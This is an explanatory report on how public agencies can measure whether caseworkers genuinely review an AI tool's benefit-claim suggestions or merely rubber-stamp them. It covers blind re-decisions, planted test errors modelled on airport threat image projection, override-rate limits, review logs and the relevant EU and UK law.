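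Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a more systematic record for companies that use AI in their own research. For a random sample of AI-generated code and analyses, a company would note what kind of review each piece had, what defects people found, how serious they were, and whether people found them during the review or later. The record would include errors that reviewers caught, which are among those that appeals miss. But people may disagree about what counts as a defect, some defects appear long afterwards, and existing checks may be better at finding human errors than AI ones. Chan and colleagues expect this record to take more effort than their other measures of how AI affects oversight.

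An agency that keeps such a record should give every claim the same time for errors to emerge, perhaps 12 months. Otherwise last month's decisions will look most accurate because nobody has had time to appeal.

Appeals are most useful for discovering what kinds of mistakes the tool makes. One successful appeal might reveal that the tool is still using last year's income limit, which could affect hundreds of other claims. The appeal also gives the agency a realistic error to use in tests.

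### Planting errors

A planted error is a suggestion that the agency makes wrong on purpose to see whether the caseworker notices. The agency knows the correct answer because it created the error, and it can give a caseworker 20 planted errors in a year instead of waiting for four real ones. Planted errors test only the caseworker, so the agency still needs re-decisions to learn how often the tool is wrong.

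To plant a wrong suggestion, an agency could start with a claim that two officers have independently decided the same way. It then reverses the tool's suggestion and rewrites any reasons the tool displays to match. It leaves the case file unchanged, so a caseworker who reads the file can find the contradiction. Someone else should check that the error can be found before the agency uses the case, because reviewers can't be judged on missing an error that nobody could have found.

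Dong and colleagues ran into this problem. They altered 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points, making some too generous and others too harsh, but excluded eight of these from the analysis. In those cases, the experts had no clear consensus, or spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video.

The agency also needs test claims with correct suggestions, so that it can calculate a false-alarm rate.

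### Fictional bombs at airports

Airport security has the most developed system of this kind. Software called threat image projection inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a planted image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it.

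As it stood in January 2020, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) banned these systems from giving any sign that a planted threat was coming. They had to show a message after a screener caught a planted threat, missed one, or responded when there was none. They also had to be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months. In the UK, operators use the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library*, an approved set of fictional threats.

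A benefits office could show a similar message as soon as the caseworker signs. The software would then cancel the signature and pass the claim, with the tool's real suggestion, to a colleague who hasn't seen the false one. It should block all letters and payments on the claim until that colleague has decided it, and someone should check every day that no claims with planted suggestions are still waiting. The office shouldn't plant false suggestions in claims from people facing eviction, because even a short delay could hurt them.

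Using copies of closed claims would remove the risk to claimants. But staff would spend time on claims that don't need a decision, and old dates or an existing payment record could reveal to them that it's a test.

### What the video raters did

In the second round of the video experiment, Dong and colleagues told the raters that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores instead of copying them, but didn't mention the planted errors. Raters marked how far they agreed with each AI score from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as catching an error. Raters caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's sound scores. They caught 55% of the errors of four points, but only 29% of the errors of two points.

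Raters revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a sound score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a faulty output without changing their rating. This may be reasonable, since raters who think the AI is wrong have good reason to keep the rating they already gave.

The difference between doubting a suggestion and rejecting it would matter more in an office where the suggestion takes effect unless someone overrides it. A caseworker who doubts a refusal but signs it anyway has let the error through. An agency should therefore count a catch only when the final decision differs from the planted suggestion, and record any doubts separately. For the same reason, the 44% isn't directly comparable with catch rates based on final decisions.

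### Why people miss rare errors

More than a quarter of the AI scores that the video raters saw were false. Errors are much less common in most offices, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

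Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They found that people became less inclined to report a target, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't change significantly. The average shift in inclination was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, though small studies reported the biggest shifts, so the true figure may be lower. The experiments involved searching images, so the findings may not fully apply to reading case files.

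If staff miss wrong suggestions because so few are wrong, planted errors might help them catch the real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added displays that always contained a T and pointed it out afterwards. False alarms remained very rare.

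The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both T and O, but every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Similarly, if all of an agency's planted errors involve a wrong income, caseworkers may learn to check income but check rent no more carefully than before. The planted errors should cover the kinds that re-decisions and appeals turn up, including the less common ones.

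Whether feedback helps seems to depend on which images it covers. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in response bias when people received feedback after every image, probably because most of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback on plants, especially missed ones. Their recommendation is compatible with the first finding because feedback on plants alone reminds people that errors occur.

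Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its full title that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. An agency that mainly wants to catch more errors should therefore also consider a second reviewer.

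Planted errors can change how staff behave, so they don't measure exactly what staff did before the tests began. If an agency plants 20 wrong suggestions among a caseworker's 400 claims, the share of wrong suggestions rises from 1% to about 6%. The caseworker may become more alert as a result, then less alert again if the tests stop.

### Do staff recognise the plants?

A test score is of little use if staff can tell which cases are tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 images containing planted threats. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another item, while in others it was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share considered unrealistic was 65% when the software had placed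 the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest putting more planted items in bags, while keeping some in trays so that screeners don't stop checking the trays. In a benefits office, the equivalent of the gun on the purse might be a suggestion to refuse someone with no income for earning too much. Subtler errors, copied from the tool's real mistakes, should be harder to recognise as tests.

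Airports can check their plants against covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through security. Buser and colleagues compared results from 1.2 million plants and 1,184 covert tests at a European airport. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on plants had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for plants.

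Plants therefore seem reasonable for comparing people or following a trend, but they probably overstate how many real errors staff catch. Suppose an agency handles 20,000 claims a year, re-decisions show that 1% of suggestions are wrong, and caseworkers catch 70% of plants. If they caught real errors at the same rate, caseworkers would miss about 60 of the 200 wrong suggestions each year. If plants are easier to catch than real errors, the true number is higher.

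### What to tell staff

The screeners at this airport knew that some bags would contain planted items, but not which ones, and their scores on these items still predicted how they did in covert tests. So an agency can probably tell caseworkers that it plants errors and still get useful results. It should also explain roughly how often it does so, who sees the results and what happens after a low score. Staff would probably discover a secret test eventually, and it could make them suspicious of every odd suggestion or of their managers.

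After each plant, the caseworker should learn what the error was and where the file contradicted it. But Buser and colleagues warn that when the system tells screeners that a suspicious image isn't a plant, they may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Caseworkers therefore need to know that the absence of a test message doesn't confirm that the suggestion was right.

Riz à Porta and colleagues report that at many airports, screeners who miss too many plants must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening. A score with such serious consequences needs to be far more precise than one used only to decide which topics to cover in training.

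### How many plants are enough?

If a caseworker catches 14 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. They might miss anywhere from half of such errors to one in seven. The table shows how the interval narrows with more planted errors.

| Plants | Caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
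| 100 | 70 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 400 | 280 | 70% | 65% to 74% |

If each caseworker in a unit of 20 receives 20 planted errors a year, the unit receives 400. That is enough to tell whether the unit catches most planted errors, but not to rank the people in it. If 50 caseworkers all had a true catch rate of 70%, two or three of them would catch half or fewer of their 20 planted errors by chance. The agency would need about 93 planted errors per caseworker to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between one who catches 70% and one who catches 50%.

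The airport data support this. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. On average, a reliability of 0.7 required 125 plants per screener in a half-year, 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481. They consider 0.7 adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for an individual. By the same formula, 20 plants would give a reliability of about 0.27.

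Caseworkers might need fewer plants if they differ more from one another than screeners do. At the airport, the number of plants needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over four years, as average scores improved and the gaps between screeners shrank. Screeners may have become more skilled or just more familiar with the images. Either way, replacing plants that nearly everyone catches would help.

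The agency also has to decide whether everyone should see the same errors. Giving all 20 caseworkers the same 20 planted errors makes their scores easier to compare, because nobody gets a harder set. But the unit's result then depends on only those 20 errors, and a few unusually easy ones could raise everybody's score. Caseworkers may also warn each other about them. Giving caseworkers different errors is better for estimating how the unit performs.

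## Which measures could reveal rubber-stamping in an agency?

Blind samples and planted errors take effort to organise, so an agency will usually want to start with the records it already has. The signs it should look for in those records depend partly on what the law requires of a review.

### What law and guidance ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for benefits. Providers have to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, and can override that output. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has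 been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of systems.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to rubber-stamping. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes official guidelines that require oversight to be more than a "token gesture" and bar organisations from avoiding the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". It adds that what counts as meaningful intervention is not yet fully settled. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, likewise finds that both the GDPR and the AI Act fall short on the quality of oversight.

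The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives practical advice, not legal interpretation. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should presume that the system is in effect making the decisions and organise its oversight accordingly. Outside auditors should also regularly examine how far staff accept the system's output uncritically.

In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, as Leiu (2026) reports in *Automated decision-making*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, then published draft guidance. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

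- review the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system and its limits
- take the relevant facts into account.

These criteria apply to every decision, so checking an occasional case isn't enough. The organisation should also record how the person was involved. The guidance isn't final. Its consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still lists the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

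None of these documents sets a numerical test, such as a minimum override rate or review time. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the closest thing to a test, which comes from an older ICO post. That post advised organisations to look for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. An agency that finds routine agreement would therefore still need to check for evidence of assessment before concluding that a reviewer is rubber-stamping.

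An organisation's own description of its reviews is weak evidence. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its output. But ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that in recruitment, most employers believed their managers were making the decisions, while the evidence suggested that the tools often were. In one case study, a tool rated candidates green, amber or red. The manager reviewed the green candidates properly but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though other candidates in the same process got a real review.

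A benefits office could have the same problem, so it should calculate every measure separately for suggested grants and suggested refusals. If the tool suggests each equally often, an overall override rate of 4% could mean that staff override 8% of suggested grants and no suggested refusals.

### What a low override rate can prove

An agency can have a low override rate without rubber-stamping if its tool is nearly always right. It can test this explanation if it has estimated the tool's error rate, the share of suggestions that are wrong, from a blind sample.

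In the framework by Schoeffer and colleagues, correct overrides are only part of the override rate, so they can't exceed it. This puts a limit on the catch rate:

catch rate = correct overrides / tool's error rate ≤ override rate / tool's error rate

Suppose staff override 0.3% of suggestions and 5% of suggestions are wrong. The catch rate can't be higher than 0.3/5, or 6%, so at least 94% of the wrong suggestions become final decisions. In an agency with 20,000 claims a year, that means 1,000 wrong suggestions and 60 overrides. Even if all 60 overrides were correct, staff would still have accepted 940 wrong suggestions.

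The table shows the highest possible catch rate for other combinations.

| Override rate | Tool wrong on 1% | Tool wrong on 5% | Tool wrong on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 30% | 6% | 3% |
| 1% | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 3% | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

This is probably the most useful thing an agency can learn from its routine records. It doesn't require first answers, and it requires the correct decision only for a sample of claims. The conclusion can also hold when the error rate is fairly uncertain. If officers re-decide 500 claims and confirm that 25 suggestions were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3.4% to 7.3%. Even at 3.4%, an override rate of 0.3% would mean that officers accepted at least 91% of the wrong suggestions.

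The sample and the override rate have to cover the same period and the same kinds of claims. An error rate measured before the income limit changed is weak evidence of what staff missed afterwards.

A high override rate does not prove that a reviewer catches errors. Reviewer C overrides 5% of suggestions at random. If the tool is 95% accurate, that is enough overrides to catch every error, but C catches only 5% of them. In principle, a reviewer could override 95% of the same tool's suggestions, all of them correct, and catch no errors.

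To get from a limit to an estimate, the agency can have the overridden claims re-decided blind too:

catch rate = override rate × share of overrides that were correct / tool's error rate

If 45 of the 60 overrides were correct, the catch rate is 0.3% × 0.75 / 5%, or 4.5%. The offices with the most reason to worry about rubber-stamping have few overrides, so checking them all takes little time.

Some of the missed errors may have been impossible to spot, like the forged payslip. But this explanation is less convincing when the error rate comes from a blind sample, because the officers found those errors using the same files.

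### Published figures from Poland and Spain

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A staff member interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the algorithm suggested a profile. Staff could change it if they recorded a justification. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?", Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) reports labour ministry data for the first half-year, when staff accepted 99.4% of the profiles, an override rate of 0.6%.

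The ministry's figure doesn't show how many profiles were wrong, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate. But it does imply that staff could have corrected at least half of the wrong profiles only if no more than 1.2% of all profiles were wrong. Such a low error rate is hard to believe, because Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the algorithm used unreliable data about people and misapplied a psychometric model. However, they also criticise how its designers defined the main thing it was supposed to measure, so in some cases there may have been no clearly correct profile to compare with.

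In the same data, 51.7% of staff made no corrections, but some of them may have profiled too few people to make any. At an override rate of 0.6%, someone who profiled 110 people would have about a 52% chance of making no corrections, even if they were as willing to make them as everyone else. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 32% of offices that made no corrections. If corrections were equally likely everywhere, an office that profiled 1,000 people would have only about a 0.2% chance of making none. Unless the offices were very small, something local must have been discouraging corrections.

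According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, and staff had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to override. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, in *Time to Question if We Should*, add that the system recorded each override, which they describe as a way of monitoring staff.

Many staff also let through profiles they thought were wrong. In 2019, researchers surveyed one randomly chosen staff member in each of 190 offices and asked what they did when a profile seemed wrong. Only 18% always corrected it, 40% usually did, 9% did about half the time, 24% usually didn't and 9% never did. Better training in spotting errors would have done little to change what happened among the third who usually or always left such profiles uncorrected. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, finds that policy, organisation,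 professional norms and technology all affected how staff oversaw it.

Overrides probably understate how much influence staff had. Staff entered most of the answers themselves, so they could have changed a profile by choosing a different answer, without recording an override. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to suit the unemployed person, though for many of them the computer was the real decision-maker. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues also think corrections probably became more common after the first half-year. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind it.

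The 0.6% figure is therefore strong evidence that corrections had very little effect in those first months, but weak evidence about the staff, because it doesn't distinguish those who never looked from those who looked, disagreed and kept quiet.

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of further domestic violence. An external audit cited by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Without the system's error rate, that figure doesn't show whether officers were exercising their own judgment. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases or fewer, officers could have caught every error, but if it is wrong in 20%, they caught at most a quarter of the errors.

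### Other signals in the logs

Public bodies seem to publish review times even more rarely than override rates, but case software often records the times. A very short time can rule out a proper review. If the documents that decide a claim run to 1,200 words, a caseworker who reads 240 words a minute needs five minutes to read them. A caseworker who signs after 20 seconds hasn't read them in that sitting, but may have read them the day before, or the screen may display the two figures that matter. A long time is only weak evidence of a proper review, because the caseworker could have left the file open while on the phone or at lunch.

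An agency can also compare review time with file length. Reviewers who read the files should usually take longer over long ones, so a median of 40 seconds for both three-page and 30-page files suggests rubber-stamping. However, the extra 27 pages could be bank statements that don't affect the decision. The agency can check this by comparing review times for claims that contain different numbers of relevant documents.

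Without tracking individual caseworkers, an agency can check whether they have enough time to review claims carefully. A caseworker with seven working hours and 40 claims has an average of at most 10.5 minutes for each. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, the caseworker can't review every claim carefully.

Like review times, records of which documents staff opened can help reveal rubber-stamping. If a caseworker approved a refusal based on income without opening the payslip, the log is evidence that they didn't check the income. But they may have had a paper copy, or seen the payslip when the claimant brought it in. Staff may also open a document without reading it.

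Recorded reasons are harder to interpret. Fifty refusals with the same sentence, "Income exceeds the limit", look like copying, but all fifty claimants may have had incomes over the limit. A reason is better evidence of a real review if it mentions a relevant fact from the file that wasn't in the suggestion, such as a one-off bonus on a payslip. This is less reliable if staff can ask a language model to write the reason. An agency could ask a few caseworkers each month to talk through a recent decision with the file open, which is harder to do without having understood the case.

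Reviewers' override rates can differ because of the work they receive. One caseworker may handle mostly new tenancies, where the tool is often wrong, and another mostly renewals. Assigning claims at random within a team removes this explanation, but rates can still differ by chance. If every caseworker had a true override rate of 1% and decided 400 claims a year, they would make four overrides each on average. About 2% of them would make none, and about 5% would make eight or more.

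If the tool reports its confidence, the agency can also check whether staff override low-confidence suggestions more often. Suppose the tool reports low confidence for a tenth of its suggestions, and is wrong on 20% of those and 3% of the rest. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct suggestions will override about 17% of the low-confidence suggestions and 3% of the others, while Reviewer C will override 5% of both.

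A flat pattern could occur without rubber-stamping if the tool's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, which the blind sample can test. A rising pattern could come from a caseworker who never opens a file but overrides whenever the screen shows low confidence, so the comparison is more informative if staff can't see the score. The agency can also compare override rates by features that make claims difficult, such as a recent rent change or irregular earnings.

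### Combining four measures

Logs can show that a review was too quick or changed too little to have caught most errors. An agency also needs some measures that depend on correct answers, because logs can't show that a review was good. The table sets out a workable combination for an agency with 20,000 claims a year. Its warning signs are starting points, because neither the law nor research supplies fixed thresholds.

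| Measure | Data | Warning sign | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous logs | Suggestion, final decision, review time, documents opened and reason for every claim | Override rate far below the tool's error rate, or many signatures too fast for anyone to have read the key documents | Re-decide all the overridden claims blind; ask staff how they review and whether they have time |
| Monthly blind sample | About 40 random claims that officers decide again from the file | The tool's error rate rises but the override rate doesn't | Repair the tool or stop using it for the affected claims; reopen similar decisions |
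| Planted errors, in rounds a few months apart | Share of planted errors the unit catches, and share of correct test suggestions it overrides | The unit misses most planted errors, or catches fewer than in the last round | Show staff what they missed; cut caseloads or add a second reviewer for that kind of claim |
| Withheld suggestions, on one claim in 20 | Decisions, review times and documents opened, with and without a suggestion | Staff open far fewer documents when they see a suggestion | Show the evidence next to the suggestion; ask for first answers for a while |

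The monthly sample of 40 claims is small, but it can give early warning if the tool suddenly gets worse. With an error rate of 5%, officers would find an average of two wrong suggestions a month. If the agency investigates whenever officers find six or more, it will have a false alarm about once in six years. If the error rate jumped to 20%, the agency would detect the change in the first month about 84% of the time. To estimate the catch rate limit, the agency should combine 12 months of samples, about 480 claims.

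Tests with planted errors are worth repeating because reliance can grow over time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can detect failures after repeated exposure. A test in the first week, when staff are still curious about a new tool, could overstate how well they will catch errors later.

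By withholding suggestions on some claims, the agency can see how the same staff handle similar claims when they decide alone, which the logs don't record. Reviewing a suggestion should normally be quicker than deciding from scratch, so some difference is no cause for concern, but a fall from 15 minutes to 50 seconds is harder to explain that way.

Two invented offices show how the measures work together. Both have an override rate of 1.5%.

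| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's error rate, from the blind sample | 5% | 1% |
| Highest possible catch rate | 30% | 100% |
| Planted errors caught | 24% | 78% |
| Agreement when staff see the suggestion | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Agreement on claims without a visible suggestion | 86% | 89% |
| Median review time with a suggestion | 50 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Median decision time without one | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

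Override rates alone don't distinguish the two offices, and neither does comparing agreement with and without visible suggestions. By the formula for withheld suggestions, the tool changed nearly nine in ten of the decisions in each office that would otherwise have differed from it. In the south office, the tool is right 99% of the time, so most of those changes corrected staff mistakes.

The remaining figures all suggest rubber-stamping in the north office. Staff there accept at least 70% of wrong suggestions, miss three quarters of the planted errors, and spend less than a minute on work that takes them a quarter of an hour without a suggestion. Any one of these figures could have an innocent explanation, but it is hard to find one that fits all three. The south office's figures give little reason for suspicion, though they don't prove that every claim gets a proper review.

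The north office's next step depends on the cause. If caseloads leave staff only a minute per claim, telling them to be more careful won't help. If the tool is wrong too often to use without careful review, the agency should repair it or stop using it. The EDPS warns against treating human oversight as a safety net that justifies a defective system. Green (2022) goes further and argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies can lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms without fixing them.

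A UK agency would also have to reconsider its legal position. The ICO tells employers in this situation either to ensure meaningful involvement in every decision or to accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), these include telling people about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Automating isn't always an option, because the law restricts automated decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. The agency's monthly sample wouldn't count as the human involvement, because the other claims would still have had no meaningful review.

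### How staff respond to being measured

An override quota is the most damaging way to use these measures. Staff can meet it by overriding suggestions at random, as reviewer C does, and it removes the best evidence of rubber-stamping from the logs. If 5% of suggestions are wrong and everyone has to override 5%, the highest possible catch rate is always 100%, however carefully staff check the suggestions. The override rate can serve as a warning sign only if the agency doesn't set a minimum.

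Pressure against overriding is just as harmful. The Polish managers who banned overrides made the algorithm look more accurate than it was. Speed targets can have a similar effect without any rule against overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. The EDPS reports that many employees processed the notices without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

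A minimum review time encourages staff to leave files open while they do something else. If an agency required three minutes per claim, it might find a cluster of signatures just after the three-minute mark, many from people who hadn't opened a document. The cluster would be good evidence of gaming, but review time would no longer be a useful signal. Similarly, tracking unedited letters encourages staff to make cosmetic edits. It is better to monitor times and edits without setting targets, and to judge the review by whether it catches errors.

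The form that staff fill in can also change the override rate. Suppose accepting a suggestion takes one click, while overriding it requires a written justification and a manager's approval. A busy caseworker with a mild doubt will tend to accept. The agency may then see a low override rate and conclude that staff aren't reviewing the suggestions, when some of them did and decided that objecting wasn't worth the time.

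Poland's rule that staff had to justify corrections may have discouraged overrides, though staff faced other pressures too. An agency needs reasons for overrides because they help it find faults in the tool. It can ask for one short reason for every decision, whether or not it matches the suggestion, and preselect neither option. It could give half of its caseworkers this simpler form for a month to measure how much the current one discourages overrides. If their override rate rose from 1% to 3% while the others' stayed the same, the current form was suppressing disagreement. The agency could then re-decide the extra overrides blind to see how many were correct.

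Detailed logs also put staff under surveillance. A record of every document opened and every pause can make them worry more about how their work looks than about whether the decision is right. Freelancers in Almog's study relied less on good recommendations, and made more mistakes, when an evaluator could see how often they followed the AI. Polish staff knew that the system recorded their corrections, which could have had the opposite effect by making them reluctant to disagree. The EDPS argues that people can oversee a system only if they don't fear consequences for overriding it, and that they shouldn't become scapegoats when it fails.

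Reporting only team figures to managers reduces this pressure, and individual figures are often too imprecise to justify a judgment. But if nobody looks at individuals, a reviewer like B can sign everything unread without being noticed in an otherwise careful team. One compromise is to let a small quality team see the individual logs. If someone's figures look odd over several months, that team can go through some of the person's files with them before reporting anything to their manager. This may show that the caseworker never opens payslips, or that they are assigned all the renewals.
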